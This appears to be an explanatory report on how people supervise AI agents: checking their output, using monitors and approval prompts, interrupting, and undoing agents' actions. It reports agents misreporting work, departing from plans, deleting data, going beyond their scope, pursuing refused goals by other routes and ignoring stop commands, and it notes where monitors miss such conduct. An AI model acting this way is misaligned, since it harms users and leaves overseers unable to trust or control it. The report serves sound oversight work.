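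People can miss defects even when they have the criteria, as they did in the programming experiment, where everyone could open the full list of requirements at any time. The assessor has to turn each criterion into a test by asking what would happen if the agent had got it wrong. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't show whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, tested this, and found the defect. For the invoices, the analyst could write a test next to each criterion before opening the table.

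Agents nearly always check their own work, so knowing that an agent has done so is little evidence that the work is correct, and independent testing is still needed. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents working through a command line. The agents tried to verify more than 99% of their completed solutions, but they detected only 61% of the wrong ones and repaired about half of those, or roughly 30% of all the wrong solutions.

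Agents' checks can still be useful when the system enforces them. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that produce computer-aided designs of solid objects. When the agents made a single attempt, 22 of 156 designs (14%) were silent failures, meaning the object was valid and the agent declared it finished, but it didn't meet the specification. The number fell to 5 and 4 in two other set-ups, a drop the paper credits to enforced verification. Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded in only 41% of attempts with several agents working together, but none of its failures were silent, so a user would have had some sign that the design needed attention.

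A second agent helps most when it has its own source of evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of long tasks, 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study cites earlier findings that a verifier with the same information as the worker adds little, and it favours independent judges and rechecking the state of the system. A second agent checking the invoices should therefore get the folder and the criteria, but not the first agent's table, and produce its own count.

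Even then, both agents may depend on the same misleading tool. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its search tools worked correctly, but the text they returned left out important details, such as a limit on the number of results. In one test, AI verifiers accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90, but rejected all 90 when the text included the missing details. Accounting software could cause the same problem by showing the first 100 ledger entries without mentioning that there are more. The analyst can guard against this by looking up the total in the software itself.

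Tests that an agent writes need checking as well. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. An AI-written check for this program wrongly ignores pairs of identical numbers and passes any program that always answers "no". When 86 Python programmers judged checks of this kind, they recognized 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and they were equally confident about both. Plain-English explanations did not help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation did.

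Trying a test on faulty data is often easier than reading its code. The analyst can delete a row from a copy of the table and run the agent's completeness check on that copy. If the check still passes, it isn't testing for completeness.

The analyst can trace a sample of the 371 matched invoices to their source by comparing each with the original document and the order. If 5% of the matches are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one wrong match, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. If only one match is wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 5% chance of including it. Because random sampling can expose a wrong rule that affects many invoices but will probably miss a single costly mistake, the analyst should also check the cases where an error is most likely or most expensive, such as credit notes, foreign invoices and the ten largest amounts. To find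 omissions like October's missing scans, the analyst has to start from the folder instead of the table.

**Asking what the agent assumed or changed can expose defects.** In one task set by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of twelve attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. Asking the agent which figures it had estimated might have exposed the estimates at once.

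Sun and colleagues tried a more systematic version by adding a review step to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In this step, Codex checked what the plan had left open, what had changed during the work and whether the evidence supported the conclusion. In one case, Codex without the review reported that it had tested a connection to a live service. With the review, it found that the test had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. The review exposed an important undisclosed issue in all five cases, but the researchers ran each case only once with the review and once without.

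### Do activity records help?

Most agents record their steps, and many products display this record so that people can check the work. The record is long and mostly irrelevant. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 records of agents using the web and found an average of twelve steps per task, only three of which a person needed to see to verify the answer.

The HANSEL system picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and shows them live, with the agent's filters and searches still in place and the relevant passages highlighted. Fourteen people used it to check the agent's answers on topics such as museum prices. Half of the answers were wrong. For the answers they got right, people took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with a standard display of links and steps. Their accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be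 chance. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Even with HANSEL, they failed to correct about a third of the wrong answers.

In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed between the summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow one and still misread a price.

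For the third study, the researchers built a display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps, and tested it on 12 new people. Those who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record, which is not a meaningful difference in a study this small. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

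Green ticks may have contributed to this, because they looked like the results of checks but only showed what the agent had claimed. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick.

More evidence doesn't always make people more confident. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answers to questions about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface, but relied on its answers about as much. Employers who want to know whether a display improves checking therefore have to measure how many planted errors people catch, rather than how confident they are or how much they trust the AI.

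AI monitors that read the record for the user can also have the necessary evidence and draw the wrong conclusion, like the five programmers who misread their own test results. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a set of tests in which eight models looked for decisions that a user ought to verify. Grouping related evidence and linking it to its source improved most of their scores. But when the researchers examined the remaining failures of three models, they found that the necessary evidence had been in view in roughly 70% to 80% of the failures on code repositories and in every failure on records of real sessions.

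Some monitors also raise so many alarms that each one is weak evidence of a problem. Even with the organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of 50 real sessions with a decision worth disclosing and 84% of 50 without one. By Bayes' rule, a flag from it multiplies the odds that a session contains such a decision by only 94/84 ≈ 1.1. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, so its flags multiply the odds by about 3.4, but it missed nearly half of the sessions with a decision worth disclosing. A monitor like GLM-5.3 can help an analyst decide where to look first, but the lack of a flag is not a good reason to skip a session.

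### When the assessor could not have done the work

All these methods are harder for someone who couldn't have produced the output, because they may not know which risks to test or what a revealing result would look like. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that even experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer works in a new language.

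In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether AI answers to very difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry exam questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each participant saw one kind of explanation or none.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
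|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is less firm than this conclusion suggests. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the fall from 54% to 47% could be chance. Overall accuracy was also the same, at 60%, for people who saw the model's reasoning and people who saw both sides. Asking an agent for the best case against its own answer takes little effort and may help, but people who did so would still accept nearly half of the wrong answers if they performed like these participants.

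A better approach is for the assessor to check something that doesn't require understanding the method. Suppose the agent writes a program to reconcile the invoices every month, and the analyst can't read code. The analyst can run it on October's folder, where the right answer is already known. A sound program will find all 412 files and recognise the credit note, and one that skips subfolders will report 400. This tests only the situations that arose in October, so the analyst should add made-up invoices for others, such as an order billed in three parts.

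Some outputs can't be checked against a known answer. If an agent recommends a new way of valuing the company's stock, the analyst can confirm the arithmetic and the sources but may be unable to test whether the method suits the business. Rereading the explanation or asking for a longer one makes it more persuasive but doesn't make the analyst a better judge of it. An analyst who can't test the method should record what they have and haven't verified and pass the decision to someone who knows the subject.

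## When should a person stop or correct an agent?

A person should step in when the expected harm of letting an agent continue outweighs the time and effort of interrupting it. The analyst saw the agent matching invoices on the amount alone. A check of the finished table might have exposed the same mistake, but by then the agent could have drafted hundreds of wrong corrections. To interrupt, the analyst has to read what the agent is doing, explain the problem and wait while it starts again, and sometimes nothing was wrong.

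### Actions that nobody can undo

The expected harm depends on the probability that the next action is wrong (p), the damage if the mistake stands (D), the cost of undoing it (U), and the probability that someone notices it in time (q):

expected harm = p × (qU + (1 − q)D).

If nobody can undo the action, noticing the mistake later doesn't help, and the expected harm is simply pD.

Suppose a $4,000 invoice has a 5% chance of being a duplicate, and checking it would take $30 worth of the analyst's time. If the agent is about to schedule the payment for tomorrow, suppose the analyst has a 90% chance of noticing a duplicate by then, and cancelling costs $40. The expected harm is about $22, which is less than the cost of checking, so the analyst should let the agent continue. If the agent is about to pay immediately and the company could never recover the money, the expected harm is $200, so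 the analyst should interrupt.

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone is likely to notice the mistake. If the chance of noticing is 30% instead of 90%, the expected harm of the scheduled payment rises to about $141, which also justifies an interruption. Some reversible actions are therefore almost as risky as irreversible ones, because their mistakes are hard to notice.

Nobody will know these probabilities during a job. But before the agent changes anything outside its own drafts, the analyst can ask whether anyone could reverse the change and whether anyone would notice if it were wrong.

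### Interrupting, correcting, taking over and handing back

*Interrupting* means pausing the agent before its next action. It is usually the least disruptive way to step in, because the analyst can look and then let the agent continue, so a suspicion is reason enough. *Correcting* means giving the agent new information or a new instruction, which requires knowing what went wrong. *Taking over* means doing some of the steps oneself. This makes sense when explaining a step would take longer than doing it, or when the step is too sensitive to delegate. *Handing back* means returning control to the agent.

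Agents often handle changed instructions badly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on website tasks in which the user added to a request, revised it or withdrew part of it midway. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done with the new request. An analyst who restates the matching rule after 150 invoices should therefore also say what to do with those 150, because the agent may otherwise apply the right rule only from invoice 151. After taking over, the analyst should tell the agent which entries have changed and ask it to list the remaining steps before it resumes.

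Refusing an agent's request doesn't always stop it from pursuing the same goal another way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the work some other way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the same limits. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Until products do this, a person who wants to reject the whole approach has to say so, for example by writing "Don't contact this supplier by any route" instead of only clicking "deny" on one email.

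### Which failures call for stepping in

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Through their own reading and a language model, they identified 23 types of failure. The model then detected at least one of these in 4,367 posts. They call the classification MANDATE, after its seven groups: misrepresentation, autonomy boundary failures, social norm violations, deceptive optimization, adherence failures, termination and resource failures, and exposure of information.

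Many of the 23 types, such as flattery, don't require anyone to stop the agent. Five matter most to someone watching the agent work. Mittal and colleagues based the example scenarios in the table on users' reports.

| Failure | Sign to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running without progress | Time and cost rise, but no output changes | An agent adding languages to an app worked for half an hour and used up the day's allowance without editing a file |
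| Departing from the plan | An action that isn't in the approved plan, or a step that is missing | An agent described a clean-up step as optional, then ran a command that emptied a live database |
| Expanding the scope | Names of files, folders or people that have nothing to do with the task | An agent told to stay in one folder changed the settings of another project |
| Not asking before a consequential act | A deletion, message or publication with no question before it | An agent asked for small code edits also uploaded them to the project's online repository before the user had reviewed them |
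| Reporting work not done | The reported result isn't there when someone looks | An agent reported creating a document, but the file was empty |

Some of these signs are easy to turn into rules. One participant in the follow-up survey limits the agent's time and number of attempts, and stops it if it repeats itself without progress. For the invoices, the analyst could check on the agent whenever ten minutes pass without a new row in the table.

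Experienced users tended to rate the more serious agent failures as harder to notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 of them to rate five types of failure each, based on descriptions and scenarios. Across the 23 types, severity and ease of noticing had a rank correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control, failing to ask before a consequential act and misreporting work all ranked as severe and hard to notice. These can happen out of sight, whereas flattery and needless questions appear in the conversation.

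Participants rated how easily they expected to notice each failure, but nobody tested whether they would. People may also judge a failure more serious partly because it is hidden. Familiarity could explain some of the correlation too, since participants rated failures they had experienced as less serious and easier to notice. Even so, an analyst who steps in only when something looks wrong will probably catch mostly minor failures. Catching the serious ones requires a safeguard that works when nobody is watching, such as an alert from the accounting system whenever the agent's login posts an entry.

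The Reddit posts can't show how often each failure happens. Running without progress made up 15.4% of the failures in the posts, and claiming work that wasn't done made up 10.3%, but these are shares of complaints, not of jobs. People write about failures that annoyed or alarmed them, rarely mention jobs that went well, and can't report failures they never noticed. Excessive flattery and apology made up only 1.3% of the failures, yet 13 of the 16 survey participants asked about it had experienced it. A failure type's rank in the posts was almost uncorrelated with the share of participants who had experienced it (0.031).

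The survey doesn't provide rates either. Respondents reported whether they had ever experienced a failure, not how many jobs it affected, and there were only 14 to 17 respondents per type.

### When people step in

Developers mostly step in when the agent misunderstands what they want. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they intervene when the agent misunderstands the task or goes in the wrong direction, 54% when its approach is wrong or overcomplicated, and 51% when it makes changes beyond the request. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. This doesn't show that risky commands need less attention, because they may be rarer than misunderstandings and are easier to miss.

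In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded interventions as they happened. Twenty people each used an agent for 20 tasks on websites, such as finding a flight within a budget. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest. They could pause the agent at any step and act themselves. They did so to correct errors, add preferences they hadn't thought to mention, and help with awkward parts of a page such as drop-down menus.

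Guo and colleagues describe each user's behaviour with four measures:

- *frequency*, the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps
- *intensity*, the person's steps divided by the agent's steps
- *position*, how far through the task the person's steps occur on average, with 1 being the end
- *handback rate*, the share of interventions after which the agent does at least one more step

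Suppose a person does steps 9, 10, 19 and 20 of a 20-step task. That is two interventions, so the frequency is 2/20 = 0.10. The intensity is 4/16 = 0.25 and the position is about 0.73. The agent resumed after the first intervention but not after the second, so the handback rate is 0.5.

Sorting users by these measures produced four types. *Hands-off* users almost never intervened. *Takeover* users intervened rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves. *Hands-on* users intervened often and did many steps, alternating with the agent. *Collaborative* users made short, relatively early interventions and consistently handed back control. Guo and colleagues set the number of groups in advance, and with only 20 people some groups must be small. The types are therefore descriptions of behaviour more than established personality types. The study doesn't show which type gets the best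 results.

If an agent could predict when its user would want to step in, it could ask at that moment and otherwise carry on. Guo and colleagues trained models to do this and tested them on 251 steps, about 15% of which involved an intervention. Their best model was right about 85.3% of the steps, but always predicting "no intervention" would have been equally accurate. The model's F1 score for predicting interventions was 0.30, where 1 means that it predicted all of them and raised no false alarms. Asking the user at every step would have scored 0.26. The paper's headline improvement of 61 to 63 percentage points is over untrained versions of the models, which were much less accurate than always predicting "no intervention".

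People who used an agent with these predictions still rated it 36.8% higher than the original participants had rated the ordinary version. That comparison involved 16 people, 12 of them new, and measured satisfaction rather than errors caught. An agent that asks at better moments may be more pleasant to use, but it can't yet replace the user's judgment about when to check its work.

### How often to look

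People who can stop an agent may still not know when they need to. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Six said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control. Participants who found an error at the end typically went back to the beginning, looked for the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything after that.

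Scheduled checks make errors quicker to find and leave less work to redo, but each check takes time. For example, an agent might do a job with 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of being right, where any mistake spoils all the later steps. With a single check at the end, the agent has to redo about 5.2 steps on average. Adding a check after step 10 reduces this to about 3.0. These figures ignore new mistakes made during the repair. The extra check therefore saves time if it takes less time than about 2.2 of the agent's steps. This limit is somewhat higher if the time saved in finding the error is also counted.

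Zhou and colleagues extended this calculation so that each step can have its own reliability and cost. They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. People finished 13.5% faster when they checked at the times the model recommended than when they checked only once, at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The researchers had fixed the agents' errors and speed in advance, so their model had better information than an analyst would have. The model also assumes a clear difference between right and wrong results.

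Checking some of the invoice matches before the agent drafts any corrections could prevent much more rework than checking the same number near the end.

### Approving a plan or approving each action

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A plan shows the whole approach before the work begins, so the user can compare it with what they wanted, while a permission prompt often shows only one command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates plans and previews of file changes as the most informative permission designs, and prompts that show a raw command on a single line, the most common kind in real products, as the least informative.

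The effects of a command can be hard to see even when the command is short. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script. Approving it permits whatever the script contains. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of the reported failures, and users' choice to approve actions automatically contributed to 80.

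The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't prove that people judge plans well. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and most permission prompts concern harmless commands that deserve approval. A test of whether people notice danger has to include dangerous actions.

Anthropic ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers and, partway through, changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a separate model decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

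The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. People would probably be more careful with their company's live database. The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that people pay less attention after repeated prompts, but people who click through prompts quickly may also reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was announcing the automatic check as the new default.

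Still, people report similar habits in real work. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Wu and colleagues found that developers who review code carefully aren't necessarily careful about permissions. Some 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Some 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who weren't.

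People did better than Anthropic's testers in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of these. They saw few prompts, and each described the action in plain language, which may explain the better result. But the studies also differ in other ways, and some of Yan's participants may have wanted the extra help. For example, most let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

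Other participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. "Never" rules blocked every action they covered. If the agent should never change a supplier's bank details, the analyst should choose "never" rather than "ask me".

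Approving a plan also has a serious limitation, because agents sometimes depart from it. The analyst can ask the agent to pause before any step outside the plan, but an agent that has ignored the plan may ignore this instruction too. Comparing the agent's changes with the plan is a better check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected file changes when reviewing code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without scrutiny, including destructive commands.

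### What automatic checks can do and what needs a person

Automatic checks are the best way to review actions that are routine, frequent and easy to reverse. A model that reads the five-hundredth request as carefully as the first has an advantage over a tired person, and Anthropic found that its check's blocking rate did not fall during long sessions. In the invoice example, an automatic check could review the agent's requests to read files and save drafts.

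But automatic checks are weaker at judging what the user has authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the missed cases, the check usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The analyst knows whether "sort out the late credits" was permission to email the suppliers, but a model has to infer it from the conversation.

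This is a good reason to have a person approve high-stakes actions, but adding ordinary prompts to an automatic check would achieve little. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Individual approval is more likely to work if it is rare and gives the person something to verify. Suppose a job involves 200 file operations and three payments. If the analyst has to approve all 203 actions, the payments won't stand out. If automatic checks handle the file operations, the analyst can spend a minute on each payment, comparing the amount with the invoice and the bank account with the supplier's record. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement directly, but it avoids two likely causes of poor performance: too many prompts and too little information.

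Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says that those who actually examine every action are arguably worse off with the automatic check. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends matching the review to the impact of an action. Low-risk steps may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact ones generally need a preview or explicit approval. A single payment belongs in the high-impact group, and so does posting 300 small corrections at once, even though any one of them would be minor.

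The automatic check should also have a rule for when to involve a person. Claude Code prompts its user to decide after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks may mean that the check is too strict for the job, or that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. The user should find out which before approving anything.

### Stopping the agent and restoring what it changed

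Telling an agent to stop may not be enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. An analyst needs a way to halt the agent that doesn't depend on it following instructions, such as ending the program or disabling its login to the accounting system.

Even ending the program may leave some work running. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) that queued output and unfinished operations can still take effect after a system aborts a task. Their server design removes the old task's authority to publish results before cleaning up what is left. The same order works for the invoices. The analyst disables the login first, then looks for queued emails, scheduled payments and any other agents that the first one started.

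Stopping an agent halfway through a set of linked corrections can leave records incomplete. If the remaining entries are harmless and will take ten seconds, the analyst can let the agent finish. If the agent is sending payments to the wrong account, the analyst should stop it immediately and deal with the incomplete records later.

The analyst should next check the ledger's history and the email system's sent folder to find out what has changed, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Such records need to exist before something goes wrong, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept logs of agents' actions or audited them.

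Restoring the earlier state after an agent acts can be hard. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of reversibility for the actions agents take through software tools. In their experiments with files, databases and web browsers, recovery depended on whether the system had saved the earlier state, what had changed since, and how the person tried to recover it. The tools' built-in labels are an imperfect guide to reversibility. For 118 of 481 tools, they implied a different class from the researchers' draft rating.

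Suppose the agent has posted 25 wrong corrections by the time the analyst stops it, and colleagues have made 60 other entries that day. Restoring last night's backup would remove all 85. Reversing only the agent's 25 would keep the colleagues' work, but the analyst needs to know which ones they are. They are easy to find if the agent has its own login or a batch number for everything it posts.

Some of an agent's actions have effects outside the company's systems. The analyst can't unsend an email to a supplier, only send a correction, and recovering a payment may depend on the supplier's goodwill. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a mechanism for reversing an agent's decisions or their effects in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

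The analyst can practise all this during a test run on ten invoices, using a copy of the ledger. They could stop the agent after it has posted six corrections, list those corrections without asking the agent, reverse them and check that the balances match their values before the test. If that doesn't work on the copy, the agent shouldn't have permission to post to the real ledger.

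## What do records of rework and overrides show about people's skills?

After a few months, the finance department has a log of what its agents produced, what people changed and what came back later for correction. A manager may struggle to tell from it which staff work well with agents, because the log usually records that someone overrode an output but not whether they were right to.

### Five measures

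| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Outputs the reviewer overrode ÷ all outputs reviewed |
| First-pass acceptance | Outputs the reviewer accepted unchanged the first time ÷ all outputs reviewed |
| Rework rate | Outputs that came back as finished but needed more work ÷ all outputs that came back as finished |
| Share of defects caught | Defective outputs the reviewer overrode ÷ all defective outputs |
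| Share of overrides justified | Defective outputs the reviewer overrode ÷ all overrides |

A company can calculate the first three from its log. For the other two, it has to know which outputs were defective, including those that nobody questioned.

Suppose two reviewers each go through 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are defective, and each overrides 40.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
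| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| First-pass acceptance | 96% | 96% |
| Defects caught | 36 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Overrides justified | 36 of 40 (90%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Good outputs overridden | 4 | 32 |
| Defects accepted | 64 | 92 |

Someone who picked 40 outputs at random would catch four defects on average, so B does only slightly better than chance. Yet A and B look identical in the log. The reason is that

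override rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f,

where d is the share of outputs that are defective, c is the share of defects caught, and f is the share of good outputs overridden. The manager knows the total but none of these three. If A's override rate falls from 4% to about 2%, the agent may be making half as many mistakes, or A may be catching half as many.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, since a person who never overrides a fallible machine isn't really reviewing it. This comparison can identify people who never override, but it can't separate A from B. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that overriding more isn't proof of good work either. A reviewer who overrides 10% of the outputs could be overriding the wrong ones.

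Rework found after acceptance is more informative, because B let through 92 defects and A only 64. But it includes only the defects that somebody finds. If a careful controller uses A's tables and a careless one uses B's, A may have the worse record.

### What happens to code that agents write

Software developers save their work in *commits*, recorded sets of changes, so researchers can trace an agent's output line by line. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) traced it in almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, collected by September 2026. The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that logs sessions with coding agents and links them to commits. The researchers replayed each agent's edits in order, marked the lines it had written, and checked which of them were in the commit.

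Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived. Developers left out 29.8%, and agents overwrote about 8% themselves, typically because the user had asked for something different. The 40.6% that didn't survive is not an error rate, because someone who asks for two versions and keeps the better one discards half the code even if neither has a defect. Code that survives can also be wrong.

Users also objected often. In the Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one message from the user and the agent's response) and pushed back after the agent had finished in 45.7%. Baumann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pushback:

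- a *correction* adds missing information, points out a misunderstanding or changes the direction of the work
- a *rejection* undoes or refuses the work without saying what would be better
- a *failure report* tells the agent that its work is broken

A failure report suggests that the agent made a mistake and the user noticed. A correction is harder to interpret, because the agent may have misread the request, or the user may have left something out or changed their mind. A person who writes poor briefs could therefore push back as often as one who checks carefully.

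Pushback also varied with the type of work, reaching 74% for requests about the visible part of an application, where a user can see at once that a button is in the wrong place. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the messages. On 100 examples labelled by people, the model correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time. It missed some pushback and wrongly labelled other messages as pushback, so its errors partly cancel out, but the true share could differ from 45.7% by several percentage points.

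A language model also sorted the sessions by the user's behaviour. *Expert nitpickers*, the most common type, keep the same goal and correct details of how the agent carries it out. *Vague requesters* leave most decisions to the agent, and *mind changers* alter the goal partway through. Frequent pushback may be a sign of skill in expert nitpickers, whereas mind changers push back largely because of their own new instructions. The types describe sessions better than they describe people. On average, a user's most common type matched about three quarters of their sessions, and even this overstates consistency because a user with only one or two sessions matches almost automatically.

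Even interruptions don't always mean something has gone wrong. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan, although only 0.1% of all actions were of this kind. Those users apparently read the plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code.

### Does more surviving code mean better code?

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both wrote part of the code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent may have produced better code in the first group, or the developers may have examined it less.

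The security results fit the second explanation. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, and 0.15 when the work was shared. But the two groups may have been building different things, and a third of the new findings concerned a single habit in configuration files. Developers pushed back about equally often in both groups, so they weren't passive. However, they could have objected without reading the code, for example by reporting that a page didn't load.

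Part of the difference comes from how the groups are defined. If a developer rewrites more than a little of the agent's code by hand, the session counts as shared, which removes some unsatisfactory output from the other group. Finding out whether the surviving code was better would require auditing it or measuring how much of it people had to repair later.

The sample has other weaknesses. The developers chose to publish their sessions, they were early users of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The sample also omits sessions in which the developer gave up and threw away everything the agent had written. If those sessions contained a fifth of all agent-written code, the true survival rate would be about 48% instead of 59.4%.

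The survival rate was 44.3% in the first data release, in April. Agents probably improved over those months, but the number of repositories also grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The 15-point rise therefore can't show how much the agents improved or whether developers got better at using them. A manager has the same problem when comparing two quarters in which the staff, the agents and the jobs all changed.

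### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions use automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

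Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when necessary. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in, which would be a gain in skill. But it acknowledges that they may be doing harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting that turns it off. People who got little out of the product had probably stopped using it before 750 sessions, so those who remain are a selected group.

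Interruptions may also replace refusals. A user who approves actions one by one can stop the agent by refusing a permission prompt. People refuse about 3% of these prompts, and refusals don't count as interruptions. With automatic approval, the same user has to interrupt instead. If this explained the whole rise, the interruption rate within each kind of session would stay constant, and only the share of automatic sessions would change, from 20% to 40%. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, people would then have to interrupt 1% of turns in manually approved sessions and 21% in automatic ones. That gap seems too wide, because many reasons for interrupting apply in both. Replacement probably explains only part of the rise.

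A language model grouped 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Some of these users had noticed a mistake, but others were adding something that should have been in the brief. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Inside Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents both this fall and its customers' more frequent interruptions favourably, and each may well be good news. But if either a rise or a fall can be good news, the direction of change alone isn't evidence of skill.

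These figures are good evidence that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience, but weak evidence that they supervise them better. In the programming experiment with silent defects, experience with agents had no detectable relationship with catching the defects. A stronger test would follow the same people on similar tasks and check how often the agent was actually wrong when they interrupted it. Repeating the study would be less informative now, because Anthropic's automatic check is the default and fewer users will have chosen how their agent's actions get approved.

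### Surveys of rework outside software

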